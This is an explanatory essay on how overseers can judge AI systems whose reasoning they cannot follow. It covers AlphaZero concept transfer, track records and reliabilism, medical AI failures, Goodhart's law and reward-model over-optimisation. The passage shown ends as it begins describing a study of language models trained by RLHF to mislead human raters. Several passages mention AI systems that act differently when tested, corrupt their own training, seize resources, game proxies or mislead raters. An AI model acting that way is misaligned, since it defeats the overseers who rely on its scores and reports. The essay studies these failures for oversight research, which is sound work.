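The most direct test of whether people can learn new knowledge from a machine comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

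The researchers treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a vector $v$. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. If $a_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred line and $a_t^{-}$ its activity at the same point in a worse line, the vector must satisfy

$$v \cdot a_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot a_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

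The concept is at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero prefers as in the one it rejects. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the concept is at most as strongly present in the preferred line. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's own games than from games between grandmasters, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

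Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to learn three or four of the concepts. For each concept, they solved about four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved about four new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
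| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing.

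Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers thought players this strong were less likely to do that. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games between the two tests would have helped separate these explanations.

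The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than written explanations. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own written descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. An overseer trained this way might get better at predicting what a system will choose without being able to explain why the choice is good. Chess players can test a choice by playing on, so an overseer who had learned a model's intuitions about turbines would have more reason than they do to worry about having learned its mistakes too.

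### Findings from scientific models

Researchers have also tried to learn new facts about nature from networks. One experiment, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), resembles Flint's story about the planets. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict simulated orbits, which it did well. They then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets, and used a program to find a formula that matched its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits, so it may have contained no general law to extract.

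Attempts with retinal photographs went better. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell male eyes from female ones, looked at which parts of the images affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in another set. For example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches. Eye specialists who had been guessing did much better after learning the differences. The same team did all the checking, but it used new data each time, which is good evidence that the differences are real and weaker evidence that the network relies on them.

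In 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou published a study of a network trained on protein sequences. They broke its internal activity down into thousands of features and found many that matched things biologists already knew. One feature responded to a short pattern typical of a certain family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein whose entry in a major database did not mention the pattern. A different database did list the pattern for that protein, which independently confirmed the match, though only for a known pattern in one more protein.

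In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente said they had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. They had examined a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. This result is easy to understand once stated, and other laboratories can test it by measuring fragments from other patients. Until they do, doctors have only the companies' evidence for it.

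In the successful cases, researchers turned part of what a network had learned into a claim that people could check without the network. Imitative generalisation and Microscope AI would need much more than this. An overseer who knows five differences between men's and women's eyes still can't tell whether the network is right about a photograph in which those differences suggest the wrong sex.

### When nothing corresponds to the diamond

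Christiano and colleagues consider what would happen if imitative generalisation worked as intended. They suppose that the SmartVault's owner thinks in terms of a network of linked variables, such as where the diamond is and whether a robber is in the room. The program searches for the change to this network that most improves the owner's predictions of the video. Ideally, the change would add something new about transistors, for example, to the owner's understanding and leave the idea of a diamond as it was.

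Their counterexample is that the best predictive model may have no variable for the diamond. The owner could use it to predict every frame of the video but could not tell from its variables whether the diamond is safe. This is an ontology mismatch. The model could also keep a variable labelled "diamond" but use it for something else, which would be worse if the owner didn't notice.

Data can outweigh the human prior, as it did with the huskies, so the prior may not rule out such a model even if people would find it implausible. If a strange model improves the log likelihood by only 0.01 per frame, it gains 10,000 over a million frames, so it scores higher overall even if its log prior is 5,000 lower.

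Some mismatches would be easy to handle. If the model records what is at each point in space, for example, the owner can search the points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a model that forecasts society using principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. But their main worry is again messy knowledge, which may not divide into recognisable concepts at all. They note that researchers recognise some of the structures inside large language models but fail to recognise many others.

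Chess, however, offers some evidence that two very different learners can arrive at some of the same ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network, which was trained without any human games. But AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces as its input, so it never had to discover that there are different kinds of pieces. A model that learns from camera images has to develop its own way of dividing what the images show into objects and categories.

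Christiano and colleagues think the owner could still make progress despite a mismatch, because the owner would have the model itself and could watch how it produces each prediction. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. Once someone found the right correspondence, it might "click into place".

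The decipherment of Linear B is a similar case. In 1952 Michael Ventris worked out that the Linear B tablets from Crete and mainland Greece were in an early form of Greek. Soon afterwards, an archaeologist read a newly found tablet using the sounds Ventris had assigned to the signs, and found the word for "tripod" beside a drawing of one. A wrong decipherment would have been very unlikely to produce that match. But Ventris had an advantage because Greek was a known language and the tablets listed ordinary goods. If the model has no concepts like ours, there may be no equally simple correspondence to find.

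The owner also needs some equivalent of the drawing. They can test a proposed correspondence on simple cases, where they know whether the diamond is there, but a wrong one could pass all these tests and fail only when a plan deceives the camera. Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people could recognise the right correspondence for any model, given enough time, instead of just hoping that people would. They had no such description.

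The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later approached the problem by looking for explanations of particular predictions. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an explanation of why a model predicts a smiling face on camera must be specific enough to show whether the model predicts that a person will be standing there or that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face.

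## What a good track record justifies

An overseer who can't find out why a model gives its answers may still know how often it has been right. Doctors often rely on this kind of evidence, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited their practice to defend black-box systems, whose workings people can't follow. Aspirin worked before anyone could explain it. London noted that psychiatrists had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still weren't sure why it works.

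He added that explanations can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. They stopped after clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to protect them. They ended the trial early because the treated people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the untreated.

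London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. He didn't think a good record justifies every use of a system. He thought regulators should limit each system to tasks it has been tested on, compare it with ordinary care in trials on patients, and keep checking it after release.

The comparison with drugs depends on the kind of test. A randomised trial compares outcomes for patients who take aspirin and similar patients who don't. An AI system's record often shows only that its predictions were correct, which is weaker support for acting on them.

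### Reliabilism

Reliabilism holds that a belief can be justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. The view owes much to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who in 1979 described a reliable process as one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. For example, people can recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly take this view of machine learning. In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán later extended it to learned models.

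In *Beyond transparency*, Durán treats reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. A track record is evidence of that tendency, but he also wants evidence about a system's technical performance, how well its developers built in the relevant scientific concepts, and whether other researchers have tested and debated its results.

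Durán's example of a misleading record is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original labels corresponded to something in the photographs. But Durán argues that the network's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted account of them.

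This is a sensible reason to distrust the network, but it makes knowledge that only data supports hard to justify, because overseers can't point to scientific concepts behind it. They can cite only technical performance and other people's tests, so computational reliabilism helps them least with this kind of knowledge, which is where they most need help.

Under reliabilism, a belief can also be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. That doesn't help an overseer much, because an overseer has to decide whether to approve something. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, therefore argue that people who act on a system's results need reasons to think it reliable, and better reasons when more is at stake. Most users can't gather this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to independent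 certifiers, who would receive a description of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise places the burden of showing reliability on developers and the authorities that use a model, because the people subject to its decisions can't be expected to have the statistical expertise to do this.

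### The comparison with human experts

London argued that a doctor's judgment also comes from a network, the one in the doctor's head, and that the doctor's explanation of it may be a rationalisation. London was replying to the common complaint that a doctor can explain a diagnosis and a black box can't. Psychologists have found such rationalisation in simpler choices. In a well-known 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

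Institutions also defer to experts they can't follow. Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during discussions of a case involving technical questions about emissions. Durán and Jongsma (2021) report in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that John Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers.

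One objection is that an expert's stated reasons can be useful even if they aren't what produced the judgment. If a doctor diagnoses a kidney problem and cites a high potassium level, a colleague can look up the blood test and decide whether it supports the diagnosis, even if the doctor began with a hunch. A model whose knowledge rests only on data may be unable to offer reasons that others can check in this way.

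Doctors and models also differ in their pattern of mistakes. A thousand doctors make many different errors, some of which colleagues catch, while a thousand hospitals that use the same model could all make the same error on the same day. Doctors' mistakes are also easier to anticipate, for example at the end of a long shift. London himself notes that a small change in apparently unrelated data can alter how much weight a network gives to different features.

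Critics also say that nobody can be held responsible for a diagnosis that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. This answer seems right but incomplete, because engineers do understand the scanners, and the hospital can ask them when an image looks wrong.

The comparison does rule out a blanket ban on opaque systems. An overseer who rejects a model for being opaque but relies on an equally opaque expert with a worse record on the same cases needs a reason other than opacity. But the objections show that two equally good records don't always deserve equal trust.

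### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has made $n$ decisions without a failure. If each decision fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 decisions, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the record can't rule out a rate just under 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 failures in the next million decisions. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. To lower the bound to one in a million, the system would need three million decisions without a failure.

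Some standards are too strict to verify this way. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing that through flight alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Engineers rely instead on what they know about the design, such as which parts can fail and what backs them up. An overseer has no such knowledge of a model's reasons if only data supports them.

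The bound also needs several assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** Suppose the 3,000 decisions are forecasts for 30 storms, and the model gets either every forecast for a storm right or every one wrong. The record then contains only 30 independent cases, and the bound rises to almost 10 per cent.
- **The cases are a fair sample of those to come.** A system tested on easy cases, or one that behaves differently when it detects a test, can have a perfect record that implies nothing about its later decisions.
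- **The system stays the same.** An update may leave the old record describing a system that no longer exists. Caputo proposes a rule for government agencies that says when a change to an AI model is large enough to require a new legal process.
- **Someone notices every failure.** If reviewers notice only one failure in five, the bound rises to 0.5 per cent.
- **Nobody chose the system because its record was clean.** If a buyer tests twenty systems that each fail once in a thousand decisions, about one of them will get through 3,000 cases without a failure by luck.

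Even when all these hold, a high overall success rate can hide errors in the cases that matter. If one turbine in 200 fails each month, a program that always predicts "no failure" is right 99.5 per cent of the time and misses every breakdown.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that some mistakes are so serious that a single one should end trust in a system, no matter how rarely it errs. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. He would first run the program again under similar conditions. If it makes the same error, the error is probably systematic, and investigators should look for the flaw in the evidence that the program was reliable. If it doesn't, the first result may have been bad luck.

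This check suits software with intermittent faults. But a trained network that always gives the same answer to the same input will repeat its error every time, however unusual the input. The check would then show that the error is systematic, but not how many other inputs would cause it. Humphreys's objection is easier to meet by considering how much harm errors do as well as how often they occur, since a failure rate of one in a thousand may be excellent for sorting post but intolerable for identifying suspects.

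### Storms missing from the record

An accurate track record may not cover the next case. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included parts that had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity, and the number recording it became too large for the space the program had for it. Durán points out that formal verification, which checks a program mathematically, would have caught the error. Such a check was possible because people had written the code and could say what it was supposed to do.

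Learned weather models are harder to check in this way, though they have the kind of record an overseer would want. They make forecasts every day, and observations show within days whether the forecasts were right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

That year, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues published an experiment on kinds of storms missing from a model's training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data, and another received the data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

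The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall. But the version trained without strong storms predicted that Category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were. The overall scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either version, even though one would have falsely reassured coastal towns.

Other versions were trained without the strong storms from one ocean region but with those from elsewhere. They showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the region where their training data had none, so the model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to strong ones. The experiment covered one model and one kind of extreme weather, but the researchers expected similar results from other AI weather models because they learn in similar ways.

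Forecasters can protect themselves against this distribution shift because they already know that a storm's strength matters. They can turn to a physics-based model when a storm may be stronger than any in the training data. Durán similarly recommends recording the conditions under which evidence of reliability holds, since a face recognition program that was reliable before the COVID-19 pandemic might fail on people in masks. But overseers can do this only for conditions they know about. Without knowing which features a model uses, nobody can be sure which changes will make its record irrelevant.

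### Asthma and pneumonia

Acting on a prediction can also make it false. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict which ones would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. When it compared a patient who died with one who survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk about 86% of the time.

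Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment helped them survive. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use the network on patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues described this case in 2015 when presenting a newer kind of readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. The new model also rated asthma patients as low-risk, but people could see this and correct it.

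Some invented figures show why more data would not have helped. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent die without it, while 10 per cent of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk is right as long as they all receive intensive care. If the hospital sends them home because of this low score, 20 per cent die. A million more records from when asthma patients received intensive care would only have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise.

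London argued that the model wasn't biased, since it correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. This is a good defence of the model, but it means that a track record supports a model only for the use that was tested. An overseer who can't see the reasons for a prediction may not realise that it depends on the treatment they are about to withdraw.

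Trials that test the decision, as London recommended, avoid this problem. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system supported the reading and decided how many radiologists should look at each image. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in that group. These results are evidence for using the system in this way, whatever features it responds to.

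A correct prediction may still leave doctors unsure what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Doctors can learn from the algorithm's record how often such warnings are right, but they must still decide how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to catch one infection early.

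### A record from another hospital

Epic, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplied a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's own figures, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 times in 100. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in 2021 that it did so only 63 times in 100. At the alert level they studied, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all stays.

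Another study from Michigan, in 2024, found one way such a record can make a model look more useful than it is. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 times in 100. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the figure fell to 53, barely better than chance. The model seemed to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its answers, though often correct, came too late to add much.

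Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, so these results describe an older version. Local training should reduce the difference between hospitals, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model that has no track record there at first.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments in the 2010s, had similar trouble when it was used in other countries. Durán reports that only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched those of local doctors, despite its reported success in the United States. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but it does show that hospitals there couldn't simply rely on its American record.

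The record can also depend on who uses the system. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers. Its map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and strong gamma rays can hide other kinds of radiation. Officers who know this will read a clear area on the map with caution, but others may walk into danger. A record that developers compiled with expert operators is therefore weak evidence of how safely new ones will use the robot. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests that when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, this should count as one more piece of evidence that the team is reliable.

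### Low and high stakes

These failures matter less if people can correct them in time. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* uses this idea to define a low-stakes situation as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In such a setting, distribution shift is affordable. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while, its developers retrain it on the new cases, and it adapts. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before the developers can train on its result, measured in decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

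$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per decision proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. With a delay of 100 decisions, this is a tenth of $\rho$ after a million decisions and a hundredth after a hundred million. The average falls because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. But if a single decision can destroy everything people value, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake and the bound gives no protection.

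Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for certain simple training problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano thought networks would probably behave similarly. His argument assumes that the overseer can score each decision correctly, but he acknowledged that the best choice may depend on facts nobody will learn for years. The low-stakes assumption also requires that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources from people before retraining changes their behaviour.

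Small decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still get steadily worse if people didn't understand the pieces. For example, a purchasing system might save a company a little money on every order while making it dependent on one supplier. Managers who score each order by its price would see an excellent record until the supplier raised its prices and the company had no one else to buy from.

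### Decisions that a record can support

A good track record is enough to justify relying on an AI for decisions that are frequent, scored soon, reversible and similar to past ones. Frequent decisions provide enough cases to estimate the failure rate, and prompt scoring reveals a change in that rate before the AI makes many more decisions. If people can reverse a decision, they can tolerate the failures that the record doesn't rule out.

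| Decision | Past cases | When the score arrives | Can people undo it? | Like the past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's temperature | Very many | Next day | Mostly | Usually |
| Deciding not to evacuate before a record storm | Few or none | Within days | No | No |
| Reading a mammogram with AI support | Many | Months or years for missed cancers | Partly | At similar clinics |
| Shutting down a turbine because of its vibration | Some | After inspection | Yes, at a cost | Not for a new make |
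| Building Christiano's accelerator | None | After years | No | No |

Only the temperature forecast clearly meets all four conditions. For mammograms, the trial makes up for the long wait for scores, because researchers waited for the missed cancers to appear before hospitals elsewhere had to decide whether to use the AI. A power station could run the turbine model for a year without acting on its predictions, then inspect some of the turbines it flagged. This would give the station its own track record at modest cost, though acting on the predictions may later change how the turbines fail.

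The model's success with smaller physics problems gives the accelerator's overseer some evidence of its ability, but the new design depends on an argument that none of those problems tested. If the same physics has effects in a small machine, the overseer can build one first and compare its readings with the model's predictions. If the effects appear only at full size, the overseer cannot establish a relevant track record through cheaper trials.

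## Judging by outcomes and the gaming of proxies

Besides tracking how often a system has been right, an overseer can score decisions by their results, then choose the decisions that score best or train the system to make them. This is outcome-based evaluation, and it doesn't require anyone to know why a decision works. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chips. Engineers can train a chip-layout system by measuring the area and power consumption of each layout. They would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design to judge how the system arrives at a layout.

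But the engineers also want chips that still work in ten years, and a power measurement taken today doesn't show whether they will. The measurement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of what they want. Overseers rely on proxies because the result they want takes too long to appear or nobody knows how to measure it. Proxy gaming means getting a better score on the proxy in ways that don't bring about that result.

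In 2020 Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by A/B test, giving two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of customers and keeping the version that does better on some measure, such as sales. Christiano expected the company to deplete everything its tests didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, customers would lose patience with it, its research would make no progress, and it would end up unable to recruit and in trouble with regulators.

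A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without any test going wrong. Suppose 200 changes each pass their test and raise weekly sales by 0.2 per cent, but also make the company's code 1 per cent slower to modify. Together, the changes raise sales by about 49 per cent, but a modification that used to take a week now takes more than seven weeks.

Real companies run many A/B tests without ending up like this, partly because an engineer can refuse a change that would wreck the code, even if it tests well. This requires judging the reasons for a change, which our overseer can't do. The company could also measure more, such as how long modifications take, but this works only for losses that somebody has noticed and can measure. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested tracking resources in general, defined as how well placed someone is to achieve a wide range of goals, but conceded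 that nobody can observe this directly.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. Basketball can illustrate three of the four.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. A coach who picks players by height alone will get some who are tall but slow, and the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height. Extremal Goodhart happens when a search reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the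 goal. Basketball players tend to be tall, but someone who wants to be taller will not grow by taking up basketball.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who gains from gaming the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the French authorities in colonial Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying for their tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they would breed and supply more tails.

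### The best-looking of a hundred plans

The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an overseer picks the plan with the highest score out of 100. Each score is the plan's true value $X$ plus an error $Z$, and the overseer sees only the score. The values and errors are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

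The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. Scores are more spread out than true values, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages about 3.5. The average true value of a plan with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winning plan's true value therefore averages only about 1.8. An overseer who could see true values would have picked a plan worth 2.5.

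Nobody has cheated in this example, and the scores are right on average across all 100 plans. The overseer is disappointed because they chose a plan for its high score, and high scores tend to include errors in the plan's favor. An overseer who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for this by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* regards this kind of Goodhart as the easiest to beat for that reason. Halving the scores makes the forecast more realistic, but if all the plans are equally prone to error, the same plan still has the highest score.

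With errors like these, a wider search still helps, because the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans has an average true value of about 2.7. The outcome is very different if a few plans have huge errors, as in the last two columns of this table, where one plan in a thousand has a flaw that gives it a score of 10 and a true value of −5.

| Plans searched | Winning score, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | Winning score, rare flaw | True value, rare flaw |
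|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

A search through ten plans rarely finds a flawed one, while a search through 10,000 almost always finds one and picks it. The score keeps improving as the search widens, so an overseer who watches only the score would conclude that wider searches are better.

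*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the result depends on how common very large errors are. Harm becomes more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not vanishingly so. Overseers often won't know whether the tail is long, because an error that affects one plan in a thousand probably won't appear in the few dozen plans they can check by hand. A planner like the SmartVault's, which searches a vast number of action sequences, is much more likely to find it.

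### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers face this problem when they train a language model on a reward model's scores, because those scores only predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far.

Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained the proxies, which were other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the rest.

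They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model's behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the answers haven't changed and grows as they do. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

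$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise at first and later fall. The slope is zero at the peak, which puts it at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

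These formulas imply that best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own. For example, with invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ would do best when choosing from about 150 answers and no better than the original model when choosing from 24 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 compared with the sponge's 0.23, but a gold score of −0.34 compared with 0.48. Of 30,000, the top-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for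 single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing training into $k$ equal rounds and retraining the proxy before each should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$.

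Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

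Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of human feedback. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

They proved this for a simplified model in which training amounts to picking from many normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, much like the overseer's choice among plans. It also closely fit the results of experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 per cent. Training further than the feedback supports risks making the model worse.

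All these experiments used a model's verdicts as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this omits another source of error, because human raters may prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Answers that people wrongly approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this further source of error on people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on general user preferences and one based on people's verdicts on this task. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple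 tests.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

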